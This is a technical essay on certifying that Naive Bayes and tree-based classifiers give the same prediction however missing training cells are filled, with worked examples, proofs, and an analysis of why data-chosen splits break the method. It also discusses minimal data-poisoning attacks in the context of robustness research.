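# Certifying random forests and gradient boosted trees against incomplete training data: can the Naive Bayes method be extended?

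## The question and the terms it uses

A classifier learns from a table of past cases, each with a known label, and predicts the label of a new case. Real tables have gaps, for example because someone skipped a question on a form or a clinic never ran a test. Most learning methods need a full table, so an analyst either deletes the incomplete rows or fills the gaps with plausible values, which is called imputation. Both choices affect the resulting classifier. Researchers who study certifiable robustness try to prove that the prediction for a particular new case would be the same however the gaps were filled.

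*Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an insurance company that wants to predict which customers will leave, or "churn". The company's table records each customer's age, income and residency (inside or outside the US). The residency cell for customer 11013 is empty, so there are two ways to complete the table, and an analyst could train one classifier on each. Both classifiers predict that customer 11014 will churn. They disagree about customer 11015, who is predicted to churn if customer 11013 lives outside the US and to stay if customer 11013 lives inside it. The company therefore doesn't need to fill in the empty cell to make a prediction for customer 11014, but it does need to find out where customer 11013 lives to make a proper prediction for customer 11015.

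An *incomplete dataset* is a training set in which some feature cells are missing (databases mark them NULL) and every label is known. A *possible world* is a complete dataset made by filling every missing cell with a value allowed for that feature. Bian and colleagues use closed-world semantics, under which a filling may only use values that already occur in the dataset. They also divide numerical features such as income into bins, five per feature in their experiments, so that each missing cell has few candidate values. The *test point*, written t, is the complete, unlabelled example that the classifiers must label. It is *certifiably robust* if the classifiers trained on all possible worlds give it the same label, and certifiably non-robust otherwise.

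Checking the definition by brute force is infeasible on any real table. A hundred missing cells with five candidates each give 5^100 possible worlds, or nearly 10^70. Bian and colleagues blanked out between 20 and 80 per cent of all cells in their experiments.

The definition of robustness uses no probabilities, so a single world with a different label makes t non-robust, however implausible that world is. Checking robustness therefore differs from multiple imputation, a statistical practice that, as *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) describes it, fills the gaps in several ways and aggregates the results. It also differs from using a learner that accepts gaps directly. The boosting library XGBoost, for instance, learns a default direction in which to send rows with an empty cell. This produces one model and one prediction, without showing whether another filling would have changed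 the prediction.

A positive answer is useful because cleaning data is slow and often needs people who know the domain. If t is robust, cleaning cannot change its predicted label, so the work is unnecessary for that prediction. The choice of imputation method doesn't matter either. *Data as a Lever* (2025) points out that picking an imputation method amounts to picking one dataset from a set of neighbours that differ only in the filled cells, and a robust test point gets the same predicted label whichever neighbour is used for training. That label may still be wrong. And if no other row contains the true value of a missing cell, the closed-world rule excludes the true dataset from the possible worlds, so the certificate does not cover it.

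In *Learning Over Dirty Data with Minimal Repairs*, Zhen, Prayoga and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard than certifiable robustness. They work with "certain models", where a single model minimises the training error in every possible world. They acknowledge that such models seldom exist, so they search for the smallest set of incomplete rows that must be repaired for one to exist. Certifiable robustness requires only that the classifiers from different worlds make the same prediction for t.

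### What remains open

Bian and colleagues decide robustness exactly for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each label by multiplying frequencies counted from the table. Their method runs in time linear in the size of the table, which is about as long as training the classifier takes. The result holds only for Naive Bayes. In their conclusion, they propose extending the study to models "with more complex structures, such as random forest and gradient boosted trees", and designing a general framework for the certifiable robustness of machine-learning classifiers. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have done either.

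Tree models are a natural next target for certification because they are so often used on tabular data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives loan approval and fraud detection as typical uses. Tree models also learn differently from Naive Bayes.

### How trees, forests and boosted ensembles learn

A decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, called *splits*, each about one feature. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) shows how a learner finds a split, using a toy hiring table with the test scores of nine applicants. The four who scored between 0 and 3 were all rejected. Of the five who scored between 5 and 9, only the one who scored 8 was rejected. The learner tries every possible cut on the score and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. Here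 that is "score at most 3", which puts four rejections in one group and four acceptances and one rejection in the other. A new applicant with a score of 7 falls into the second group, where most were accepted, so the tree predicts acceptance.

With more features and rows, the learner repeats the search inside each new group until the group is pure or too small to split, or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The final groups are the leaves, and each leaf predicts the majority label of its training rows. The procedure is called greedy because the learner takes the best split available at each step and never revises it. The value filled into an empty cell can affect both which split the learner chooses and which side of that split the row goes to.

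Single trees are unstable, so a random forest grows many of them, often hundreds, to average out the instability. The learner trains each tree on rows drawn at random, with replacement, from the original table. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024) explains that some rows therefore appear several times in a tree's training set and others not at all. In a large table, each tree's training set omits about 37 per cent of the rows. To make the trees differ further, the learner considers only a random subset of the features at each split. To classify t, the forest takes a vote among the trees and returns the label with the most votes.

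The random draws complicate the definition of robustness. Two forests grown on the same complete table can classify t differently because of the draws alone. Meyer and colleagues avoid this problem by defining robustness for a deterministic learner, one that always returns the same classifier from the same table. For a forest, this means fixing the seed of the random number generator in advance. Each tree then receives the same rows in every possible world, because filling a cell doesn't add or remove rows.

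Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but builds them in sequence. The learner starts with the same crude guess for every row and measures the error on each. It then grows a small regression tree, whose leaves hold numbers instead of labels, to predict those errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to each row's running score, measures the errors again, and fits the next tree to the remaining errors. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) describes this more formally: each new tree approximates the direction in which the overall error falls fastest, which is where the word "gradient" comes from. The final prediction depends on the sum of all the trees' scores. Unlike the trees in a forest, which are trained independently, each boosted tree after the first is trained on targets that depend on the earlier trees' errors, so one uncertain cell in the first tree's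 training data can alter the training data of all the rest.

### What may change in the data

A certificate holds only against a stated set of changes to the data. The security literature calls this set a *threat model*, even when there is no attacker. Changing the data on purpose to alter the predictions is called *poisoning*. Certificates for trees exist under several threat models, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

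In the setting of Bian and colleagues, only the values of the missing cells are uncertain. The number of rows, the labels, and the positions of the missing cells are known. Any number of cells may be missing.

Other work lets whole rows vary. Meyer and colleagues consider tables that lack up to a given number of rows, perhaps because a survey skipped low-income neighbourhoods, and tables that contain up to a given number of fake rows. They call the first case "missing data", which is confusing here because they mean complete records, including labels, that never reached the table. The earlier *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) covers only fake rows.

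Labels can also be wrong, even when every feature is right. A bank's historical records may contain rejections that were due to discrimination, or an applicant may tamper with past decisions so that the bank's model approves his loan. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers the second case, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also deals with wrong labels. Here too, allowing for a few errors produces an enormous number of possible datasets. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if up to 1 per cent of 1,000 women in a table may have received a wrong negative label, the table has more than 10^23 versions.

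A certificate against wrong labels does not protect against empty cells, but a certificate against added and removed rows can. Suppose that r rows of a table have gaps, and that these are filled in any one way. Every other possible world then results from removing at most those r rows and adding r others. A proof that the prediction stays the same when any r rows are removed and any r rows are added therefore covers all the possible worlds. It also covers many datasets that are not possible worlds, including ones with different labels, so it will fail for many test points that are robust to the gaps.

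Bian and colleagues' question does not cover changes to the test input, which are made after training, when the model is fixed. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests whether small alterations to network traffic can evade a trained forest. Meyer and colleagues consider this the simpler problem because it doesn't require reasoning about what the learner would have done with other data. The question also excludes missing values in the test point, which *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) handles for trees that are already trained.

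### Sound and exact certificates

A certificate is *sound* if every prediction it certifies is robust. It is *exact* if it is sound and also certifies every robust prediction. The Naive Bayes algorithm is exact. The method of Meyer and colleagues for single trees is sound but not exact. When it fails to certify a prediction, the prediction may still be robust, because the analysis includes some outcomes that cannot occur.

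Sampling gives neither property. One baseline in Bian and colleagues' comparison draws 100 possible worlds at random, trains on each, and declares t robust if all 100 predictions agree. This can wrongly declare t robust when the worlds that lead to a different prediction are rare. Even if there were billions of them among 10^70 worlds, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include none.

A program that always answers "cannot certify" is sound but useless. For a method that is not exact, the share of predictions it certifies therefore matters as much as the proof that it is sound. A low share may mean that the predictions really are fragile, or that the method is too coarse to certify robust ones.

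### The nearest work

*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) is, judging by its title, the work closest to an answer. A generative forest is a probabilistic extension of a random forest, so the paper covers both Naive Bayes, the solved case, and a relative of random forests, one of the open cases. But Detavernier and De Bock start from a trained model and ask how far its probabilities can move before the prediction changes. They use that distance to measure how trustworthy the prediction is, and find that predictions with a larger distance tend to be correct more often. The distance is not linked to missing values in the training data. A missing value may shift one probability a great deal and another not at all. It may also lead the learner to grow a different tree, which their analysis does not cover.

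Other researchers also start from uncertain training data, but with other kinds of model. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) sets out to construct the set of all models that the possible datasets could produce, and to bound those models' predictions for a test point. Its results are for linear models. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) does something similar for neural networks, computing a lower and an upper bound for every parameter after each training step. This approach relies on the network having the same parameters whichever dataset it is trained on, so that each parameter can have a range. Trees have no such fixed set of parameters. A tree trained on one possible dataset may test income first and age second, while a tree trained on another may test only residency.

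## How the Naive Bayes certificate works

Naive Bayes scores each label by multiplying frequencies, and Bian and colleagues call this score the support value. Suppose the table has n rows and d features. Let N_l be the number of rows with label l, and let E_lj be the number of those rows that have the same value as t for feature j. The support value of label l is then

S(l | t) = (N_l / n) × (E_l1 / N_l) × (E_l2 / N_l) × … × (E_ld / N_l)

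The first factor estimates the probability of the label. Each of the others estimates the probability of one of t's values given that label. Multiplying them assumes that the features are independent given the label, which is why the method is called "naive". The classifier predicts the label with the highest support. The certificate is valid even if the independence assumption is false, because it concerns only what the classifier would predict.

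### The lowest and highest support

Missing cells make some of the counts uncertain. Let M_lj be the number of rows with label l in which feature j is missing, and let α_lj be the number of these missing cells that contain t's value in a given possible world. Then α_lj lies between 0 and M_lj, and the factor for feature j becomes (E_lj + α_lj) / N_l. Nothing else in the formula changes, since n and N_l are the same in every world.

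Each factor grows with its own α_lj, and no factor is negative. The product is therefore largest when every missing cell in the rows of label l agrees with t, and smallest when every one of them disagrees:

highest S(l | t) = (N_l / n) × the product over all features of (E_lj + M_lj) / N_l

lowest S(l | t) = (N_l / n) × the product over all features of E_lj / N_l

It makes no difference how many candidate values a cell has. All values other than t's have the same effect on the support.

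The test point is certifiably robust if and only if some label's lowest support is greater than the highest support of every other label.

Bian and colleagues illustrate the test with a table of nine rows and two features, X and Y. Here it is with the labels renamed "yes" and "no", and with the letters e to h for four values that play no part in the calculation:

| Row | X | Y | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
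| 1 | a | b | yes |
| 2 | c | b | yes |
| 3 | a | d | yes |
| 4 | a | NULL | yes |
| 5 | a | b | no |
| 6 | b | c | no |
| 7 | NULL | e | no |
| 8 | NULL | f | no |
| 9 | g | h | no |

The test point is t = (a, b). Among the four "yes" rows, three have X = a. Two have Y = b, and a third might. The lowest support for "yes" is therefore 4/9 × 3/4 × 2/4 = 1/6. Among the five "no" rows, one has X = a and two more might, while one has Y = b. The highest support for "no" is therefore 5/9 × 3/5 × 1/5 = 1/15. Since 1/6 is greater than 1/15, the prediction is "yes" in every possible world. In this example, each of the three missing cells can take any of the table's eight distinct values, so there are 8^3 = 512 possible worlds, and the test covers them all by comparing two products.

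### Why the test is exact

One half of the proof shows that the test is sound. Suppose the lowest support of label l is greater than the highest support of every other label. In any possible world, the support of l is at least its lowest value, and the support of any other label is at most its highest value. So l has the highest support in every world, and t is robust.

The other half shows that the test finds every robust test point. Suppose t gets label l in every world, but some other label l′ has a highest support at least as great as the lowest support of l. There is a world D1 in which l has its lowest support, and a world D2 in which l′ has its highest. A third world can combine the rows labelled l from D1 with the rows labelled l′ from D2, and take any remaining rows from either. There, l has its lowest support and l′ has its highest, so l does not have the greater support. This contradicts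 the assumption that t gets label l in every world.

Building the third world is the decisive step, and it is possible because each row has exactly one label, so the rows that determine the support of l and the rows that determine the support of l′ do not overlap. In the example, the worst world for "yes" has d in row 4, the best world for "no" has a in rows 7 and 8, and a single world can have all three values. If one missing cell affected both supports, the worst case for one label might need a in that cell while the best case for the other needed c, so the two extremes would belong to different worlds. Comparing them would still be sound, but it would reject some robust test points because of a combination that cannot occur.

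The method depends on two properties of Naive Bayes. The first, *monotone counts*, is that putting t's value in a missing cell never lowers the support of that row's label, whatever the other cells contain. The best and worst value for each cell are therefore known without a search, which makes the extremes of support quick to compute. The second, *separation by label*, is that a missing cell affects the support of only one label, which makes the comparison between these extremes exact. The first property fails in trees that choose their splits from the data.

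Both properties also depend on Bian and colleagues' assumptions that every label is known and that each gap can take any allowed value regardless of the others. If a row's label were missing, the row might count towards either of two labels, and N_l would vary between worlds. If the gaps were linked, for example because two customers must live at the same address, the world assembled from D1 and D2 might break the link.

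### Ties, zeros and values outside the table

The test requires one label's lowest support to be strictly greater than another's highest support, so it treats a tie as non-robust. This can be wrong if the classifier breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing whichever label comes first in a list. If the first label's lowest support equals the highest support of another, the first label still wins in every world, but the test would classify the point as non-robust. Accepting equality wherever the tie-breaking rule favours the label under test fixes this, and the proof still works.

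Zeros have a larger effect because the support is a product, so a single zero count makes the whole support zero. If no row labelled l is known to have t's value for feature j, the lowest support of l is zero, and l cannot pass the test however well t matches on the other features. This can easily happen when a label is rare and the table has many features and many gaps. Most practical implementations of Naive Bayes avoid zeros by smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. Bian and colleagues use unsmoothed frequencies, but their argument also works with smoothing as long as the constant and the list of allowed values are fixed in advance, because each factor still grows with α_lj and each gap still affects only one label.

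The formulas for the extremes also assume that a missing cell can either agree or disagree with t. Under the closed-world rule, this assumption can fail. If t's value for a feature appears nowhere in the table, no missing cell can take that value, and the formula for the highest support gives a number that is too high. If t's value is the only one allowed for a feature, every missing cell in that column must agree with t, and the formula for the lowest support gives a number that is too low. A program can check each feature for both cases and adjust the counts.

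For Naive Bayes, the closed-world rule otherwise does little harm, even when the true value of a missing cell appears nowhere else in the table. If t's value does appear in the table, the true value must differ from it. The true value then has the same effect as any other value that disagrees with t, and the lowest support already allows for such a value. The certificate therefore covers the true dataset, even though that dataset is not one of the possible worlds. This is specific to classifiers that use only whether each cell matches t.

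### Where the bounds came from and what the index adds

The bounds are more than twenty years older than the work of Bian and colleagues, who credit the lemma to a 2001 article by Marco Ramoni and Paola Sebastiani on robust Bayes classifiers. Earlier, in *Robust Parameter Learning in Bayesian Networks with Missing Data* (1997), Ramoni and Sebastiani computed the extreme points of the set of probability distributions consistent with an incomplete database. They did so for Bayesian networks, a family of probability models of which Naive Bayes is one of the simplest. In *Robust Learning with Missing Data* (2001), they argued that when nothing is known about why cells are missing, an incomplete database can only limit the set of possible estimates. They found their estimator more robust than Gibbs sampling and the EM algorithm, two popular ways of estimating probabilities from incomplete data,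 and applied it to a Naive Bayes classifier.

Counting takes almost all of the test's linear running time, O(nd). Computing the extremes for m labels from these counts takes O(md) steps.

Bian and colleagues add a faster method for testing several points. Running the original test separately on k points means reading the table k times, which takes O(knd) time. The faster method reads the table once and builds an index of how often each value of each feature occurs with each label. It then looks up the counts it needs for each test point, so the total time is O(nd + kmd). One of their datasets, on classifying stars, has 100,000 rows, 18 features and 3 labels. Testing 16 points separately means examining about 29 million cells. With the index, the program examines 1.8 million cells once and then looks up fewer than a thousand sets of counts.

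### Counting the worlds behind each prediction

The test does not distinguish a prediction that changes in one world from one that changes in half of them. In an earlier preprint of the same work, *Certifiable Robustness for Naive Bayes Classifiers*, Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) also ask how many worlds lead to each label.

Another table in the preprint has the same five "no" rows as the table above, but its "yes" rows match t = (a, b) less closely. Two of the four have X = a, one has Y = b, and another is missing its Y value. The lowest support for "yes" is now 4/9 × 2/4 × 1/4 = 1/18, which is less than 1/15, the highest support for "no". So t is not robust.

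Each of the three gaps can take any of the ten values in this table, which gives 1,000 worlds. The algorithm in the preprint avoids training a classifier on each world by grouping them into batches. Two worlds belong to the same batch if, for every label and feature, the same number of gaps agree with t. All the worlds in a batch have the same support values, so they lead to the same prediction. Here the "yes" gap either agrees or doesn't, and zero, one or two of the "no" gaps agree, so there are six batches.

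The size of each batch can be calculated directly. Suppose δ values are allowed in each gap, and exactly β of the M gaps for some label and feature agree with t. There are "M choose β" ways to pick which gaps agree, and (δ − 1)^(M − β) ways to fill the others with values that disagree. Multiplying these counts over all labels and features gives the number of worlds in the batch. In the example, "no" has the higher support in only one batch, where the "yes" gap disagrees with t and both "no" gaps agree. That batch contains 9 × 1 = 9 worlds, so the classifier predicts "yes" in the other 991 of the 1,000 worlds. A random sample of 100 worlds would miss all nine exceptions about 40 per cent of the time.

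This method takes far less computation than listing every world, but it is still impractical. A batch is defined by md numbers, each of which can be as large as n, so there may be around n^(md) batches. Training a classifier for each one brings the total running time to O(d n^(md+1)). With 3 labels and 18 features, the exponent is 55. Bian and colleagues left the counting algorithm out of their experiments because of this running time. They conjectured that the problem is #P-hard when the number of features is not fixed in advance. Researchers generally believe that #P-hard problems, which involve counting solutions, have no efficient algorithm.

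Handling each label separately would make the count faster. The rows of different labels are independent, so a program could list each label's possible support values and the number of fillings that produce each one. In the example, "yes" has a support of 1/18 in nine fillings and 1/9 in one. "No" has a support of 1/45 in 81 fillings, 2/45 in 18 and 3/45 in one. Comparing the two lists gives the same nine exceptions. The number of cases then grows roughly as n^d for each label, instead of n^(md) for all the labels together. That is still exponential in the number of features, so it doesn't conflict with the conjecture.

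### How few cells can change a prediction

Bian and colleagues also study the reverse problem of how few cells an attacker would have to blank out in a complete table to make t non-robust. They prove that this number equals the fewest cells whose values the attacker would have to change to alter the prediction. The two numbers are equal because the original table is always one of the possible worlds of the blanked-out table, and any possible world that gives a different label differs from the original only in the blanked cells.

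The answer therefore also measures how well t withstands tampering. If the smallest number is 100, changing 99 or fewer feature cells anywhere in the table cannot alter the prediction. The attacker in this threat model cannot change labels, add rows, or remove rows.

Suppose the original table gives t the label "yes". An attacker who wants "no" has two useful kinds of change. They can replace values that match t in the "yes" rows, which lowers the support for "yes", or insert values that match t in the "no" rows, which raises the support for "no". In both cases, the most effective change is to the feature with the smallest matching count. Changing a count by one changes the product of all the counts by the product of the others, which is largest when the changed count is the smallest.

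Another nine-row example from Bian and colleagues shows how much each successive change lowers a label's support. Of the four "yes" rows, two match t on X and three match on Y, so the support for "yes" is 1/6. Of the five "no" rows, one matches on X and two on Y, so the support for "no" is 2/45. Replacing one of the matching X values in the "yes" rows lowers their support to 1/12, and replacing the other lowers it to zero, so each change removes 1/12. In general, the smallest count is still the smallest after it drops by one, so the attacker keeps reducing the same count and lowers the support by the same amount each time.

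By contrast, the gains from raising the support for "no" never shrink. The matching counts go from 1 and 2 to 2 and 2, then 3 and 2, then 3 and 3. The support rises from 2/45 to 4/45, 6/45 and 9/45, so the third gain is larger than the first two. As the smaller counts grow, each further increase is multiplied by larger numbers.

These two patterns explain why the attacker need not mix the two kinds of change. Suppose the attacker has a fixed number of changes to make, and switches them one at a time from lowering the support for "yes" to raising the support for "no". Each switch gives up a constant amount of lowering and adds an amount of raising that never gets smaller, so it is at least as good for the attacker as the switch before it. If one switch is worthwhile, all the later ones are too. The attacker can therefore always do best by only raising or only lowering. In the example, two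 lowering changes are enough, while raising alone takes three. One change of each kind also works, but that is still two changes.

The algorithm of Bian and colleagues tries both pure strategies against each alternative label and keeps the cheapest. It takes O(nmd) time.

The proof does not cover two special cases. Suppose two labels have the same number of rows, with matching counts of 1 and 50 for "yes" and 0 and 3 for "no". Lowering the 1 to 0 takes one change and ties the two labels at zero support. The algorithm stops there, in keeping with the rule that a tie is non-robust. To give "no" strictly greater support, the attacker must also raise its 0 to 1. Without lowering any count, the attacker would need twelve changes, and lowering counts alone would never succeed because the support for "no" would stay at zero.

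The second case arises when a label has so few rows that the attacker runs out of cells to change. Suppose "no" has a single row, which matches t on one of two features, and "yes" has 100 rows, of which 50 match on each feature. Reaching a tie takes 50 changes by lowering alone, but only 49 if the attacker makes one raising change and then 48 lowering changes. The greedy method can therefore miss the true minimum when a label is very rare, but the proof holds as long as the cells don't run out.

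### Several test points at once

Finding the smallest attack becomes much harder when the attacker wants to make several test points non-robust at the same time. Changing one cell can affect every test point that has the value in question, so the best change for one point may be a poor one for the group. Bian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for tables with three or more features, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

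Their proof uses vertex cover, a well-known hard problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. The task is to choose as few points as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen end. Bian and colleagues turn each point in the graph into a feature value and each edge into a test point containing the two values at its ends. They build a table in which each of these values occurs exactly once among the rows with the predicted label. Changing that one cell reduces the label's support to zero for every test point that contains the value, just as choosing a point in the graph covers every edge that meets it. They also make the test points' remaining values so common under the predicted label that no other kind of attack needs fewer changes.

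The paper's small example has six test points, each containing two of the values a to e: ab, bc, cd, ad, de and ae. Changing the only cell containing a flips the three test points that include a. Changing c and d as well flips the other three. No two values cover all six pairs, so the smallest attack that flips every test point changes three cells.

Bian and colleagues offer a heuristic that solves the problem for each test point separately and blanks out all the cells found. This always makes every point non-robust, but it may blank out more cells than necessary. Although finding the smallest attack is hard, checking whether many given test points are robust remains easy.

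### The experiments

Bian and colleagues tested their algorithms on ten public datasets from Kaggle. The smallest, on heart disease, has 918 rows, and the largest, on credit cards, has 568,630. The researchers list 8 to 96 features and two to four labels for each dataset. The datasets were complete, so the researchers blanked out cells at random, at rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. They trained on 80 per cent of the rows and picked between 1 and 16 test points from the rest.

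With 16 test points, the index made the test almost 20 times faster in the comparison that varied the share of missing cells, and 10 times faster in the one that varied the number of test points. For a single test point, building the index could take more time than using it saved. The running time hardly changed with the share of missing cells. The sampling baseline was much slower.

The preprint used four of the ten datasets and up to 32 test points, and its largest speed-up was 19.5 times. It also included tables in which all the missing values fell in a randomly chosen fifth of the features, but this did not affect the speed. On these four datasets, ordinary training and prediction took between 0.07 and 2.8 seconds, and the indexed test took about as long.

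In the poisoning experiments, Bian and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with two simpler attacks. One blanked out random cells until t became non-robust. The other picked an alternative label at random and then mixed raising and lowering changes at random. For single test points, the greedy algorithm needed the smallest share of cells on every dataset. Bian and colleagues describe the shares as often low, and much lower for a fitness-club dataset than for one on wine quality, and conclude that Naive Bayes is sensitive to data quality. However, these shares are for missing cells that were carefully chosen, and the random attack always needed more.

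Neither the main text nor the additional results in Appendix C report what share of the test points was certifiably robust. The experiments therefore show that the test is fast, but not how often it would let an analyst skip cleaning the data.

The formulas give a rough estimate of how much two labels must differ for the first to pass the test. Suppose the labels have equally many rows and a share p of the cells is missing at random. Suppose also that, in the complete table, each of t's values occurs in a share q of the first label's rows and a share r of the second label's rows. The factors in the first label's lowest support are then about (1 − p)q, and those in the second label's highest support are about (1 − p)r + p. The first label can pass only if q − r is greater than p / (1 − p). This means t's values must be over 25 percentage points more common under the first label when 20 per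 cent of cells are missing, and about 67 points more common when 40 per cent are missing.

At 50 per cent or more, no difference is large enough, because q − r cannot exceed 1. A prediction can then pass only if the first label is much more common than the second. With eight features, the first label would need about 26 times as many rows at a missing rate of 60 per cent, and about 65,000 times as many at 80 per cent. So at the two highest rates in the experiments, almost every test point must have been non-robust unless one label dominated the table. A better algorithm could not certify more predictions, because the test already certifies every robust one, apart from the special cases involving ties and restricted values.

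## Why the argument fails when the data choose the splits

The two properties behind the Naive Bayes certificate, monotone counts and separation by label, also hold for a tree whose splits do not depend on the incomplete table. They fail when the learner uses that table to choose the splits, as nearly all tree learners do.

### A tree with a fixed structure

In a fixed-structure tree, every split is fixed in advance, and the training rows only fill the leaves. The prediction for t is the majority label in the leaf that t reaches, so it depends only on the training rows in that leaf.

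Suppose the path to that leaf requires an age above 40 and an income of at most 30,000. A row with age 50 and income 20,000 *must* reach the leaf in every possible world. A row with age 35 *cannot* reach it, even if its income is missing. A row with age 50 and no recorded income *may* reach it, because some allowed incomes are low enough and others are too high. If the path tests one feature several times, a filled-in value has to pass all of those tests, so a program can start by listing, for each feature on the path, the allowed values that do. A missing value cannot keep the row out of the leaf if every allowed value passes, and it always keeps the row out if none does.

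Let must(l) be the number of rows with label l that must reach the leaf, and may(l) the number that may. The test point is certifiably robust if and only if some label l satisfies

must(l) > must(l′) + may(l′) for every other label l′

The proof follows the one for Naive Bayes. The test is sound because the leaf always contains at least must(l) rows with label l and at most must(l′) + may(l′) rows with label l′.

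It is exact because each row has one label and can be filled in independently of the others, so a single world can keep every "may" row labelled l out of the leaf and send every "may" row labelled l′ into it. If the inequality fails for l′, the leaf in that world has at least as many rows labelled l′ as rows labelled l, so l does not win there.

The program checks each row once against each feature on the path, so the running time is O(nd), as for Naive Bayes. Ties need the same adjustment as before. A leaf that is empty in some world also needs a rule for its prediction. If that rule favours l, the test can miss a robust point.

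Missing cells in features that are not on the path have no effect, whereas in Naive Bayes every feature counts. But the longer the path, the more likely a row is to be missing a cell that the path tests. If 20 per cent of cells are missing at random, a row that belongs in the leaf has a 51 per cent chance of having all its tested cells present when the path tests three features, and a 26 per cent chance when it tests six. The other rows become "may" rows, which the program leaves out when it tests their own label and counts in full when it tests a rival label.

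### One gap that changes the split

A greedy learner picks the split with the lowest score. A common score is the Gini index, which Brophy and Lowd (2020) describe in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*. It measures how mixed the labels are on each side of a split and averages the two sides, weighted by size. Multiplying it by the number of rows simplifies the arithmetic without changing the ranking of splits. With two labels, a side containing p rows of one and q of the other then adds 2pq / (p + q) to the score, so a side with only one label adds nothing.

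Consider a table of 13 rows with two features, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. One cell is missing.

| Label | Rows | A = 1 | A = 0 | A missing | B = 1 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+" | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "−" | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The learner may make only one split, and the test point is t = (A = 1, B = 1). Splitting on B puts two "+" rows and one "−" row on t's side, and two "+" rows and eight "−" rows on the other. The Gini impurity multiplied by the number of rows is 1.33 on t's side and 3.20 on the other. The total is 4.53 however the missing value is filled in, but the total for splitting on A depends on that value.

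| Filling | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chosen split | Leaf of t | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 4.44 | 4.53 | A | 4 "+", 5 "−" | "−" |
| A = 0 | 5.35 | 4.53 | B | 2 "+", 1 "−" | "+" |

The incomplete row is labelled "+". The tree predicts "−" when the row's missing cell agrees with t and "+" when it disagrees. Agreement with t therefore moves the prediction away from the row's own label, so monotone counts fails. This happens because A = 1 leaves four "−" rows alone on the other side of the split, so A scores better as a split, even though most rows on t's side are also "−".

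Treating each label separately fails too. No "−" row has a missing value, yet the leaf containing t has five "−" rows in one possible world and one in the other. The split criterion is computed from the rows of all labels together, so a missing value in a "+" row can determine which "−" rows end up in the same leaf as t.

Naive Bayes predicts "+" in both worlds. Its support for "+" is 4/13 × 4/4 × 2/4 = 0.154 when the missing value matches t and 4/13 × 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.115 when it doesn't. Its support for "−" is 9/13 × 5/9 × 1/9 = 0.043 in both cases.

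Either split would give a certifiable prediction for t if it were fixed in advance. With A fixed, five "−" rows must reach the leaf, while three "+" rows must and one more may, so "−" passes by five to four. With B fixed, "+" passes by two to one. The prediction is fragile only because the learner can choose either split, and the two resulting trees disagree.

Training on only the two extreme worlds, in which all the gaps agree with t or all disagree, does not make the method sound, as a slightly larger table shows. Suppose A is missing from all four "+" rows, and a tenth "−" row is added with A = 0 and B = 0. There are now 16 worlds, and the cost of B is 4.61 in all of them. If all four gaps are 1, or all four are 0, the cost of A is 4.44, so the learner splits on A and predicts "−". If one or three of the gaps are 1, the cost of A is 5.42, and if two are, it is 5.71. In those 14 worlds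 the learner splits on B and predicts "+", so checking only the extreme worlds would wrongly certify "−".

This follows from the shape of the Gini cost. As a feature's missing values in rows of one label change from 0 to 1 one at a time, its cost follows a concave curve. The lowest cost is at one of the ends, but the highest may be anywhere between them. The filling that makes a split least attractive can therefore be a mixture of 0s and 1s, which a comparison of only the all-0 and all-1 fillings would miss.

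### How hard exact certification is

No published result appears to settle how hard it is to decide certifiable robustness exactly for a greedily learned tree. Two worlds with different predictions for t prove that t is not robust, and this is easy to check by training a tree on each. It is unclear whether an algorithm can always find such a pair quickly when one exists.

The method can be extended to a tree with a single split, binary features and two labels. The tree splits on the feature with the lowest score. A feature's score, and the label it would give the test point t, depend only on how many missing values in its column are filled with 1 in the "+" rows and how many in the "−" rows. With n rows, each feature has at most about n² such combinations, so a program can try them all. A combination can win if its score is lower than the highest score each other feature can reach, because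 the columns can be filled independently and the other features can all reach their highest scores at once. The test point is robust if every combination that can win gives it the same label. For d features, this check takes roughly dn² steps.

The argument fails at the second level of the tree. Suppose the learner splits on A first and then compares B with C among the rows where A = 1. A row with a missing A may or may not be among them. If it is, it affects the split scores of both B and C, so the two scores no longer vary independently. Finding the worst filling then means choosing a set of rows by their combined effect on several scores, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of rows missing A.

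Hardness results exist for related problems, but none settles this one. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) cites a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a tree of a given size or depth can represent a dataset, but a greedy learner builds its tree without solving that problem. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether fewer than a given number of label changes can alter a prediction, but this result is for linear classifiers with all features known.

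Missing values in a test point are much easier to handle once the tree has been trained. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives an algorithm that checks at each leaf whether the known values are enough to force that leaf's class. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* rewrites the tree as a minimal logical formula and proves that the formula gives an incomplete point a label exactly when every completion gets that label. Both methods start from a known tree, but missing values in the training data leave the tree itself uncertain.

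### Ways to hold the splits still

A fixed structure is much easier to certify, so one option is to choose the splits at random. A completely random tree draws each node's feature and threshold without using the rows, so with a fixed seed it has the same structure in every world.

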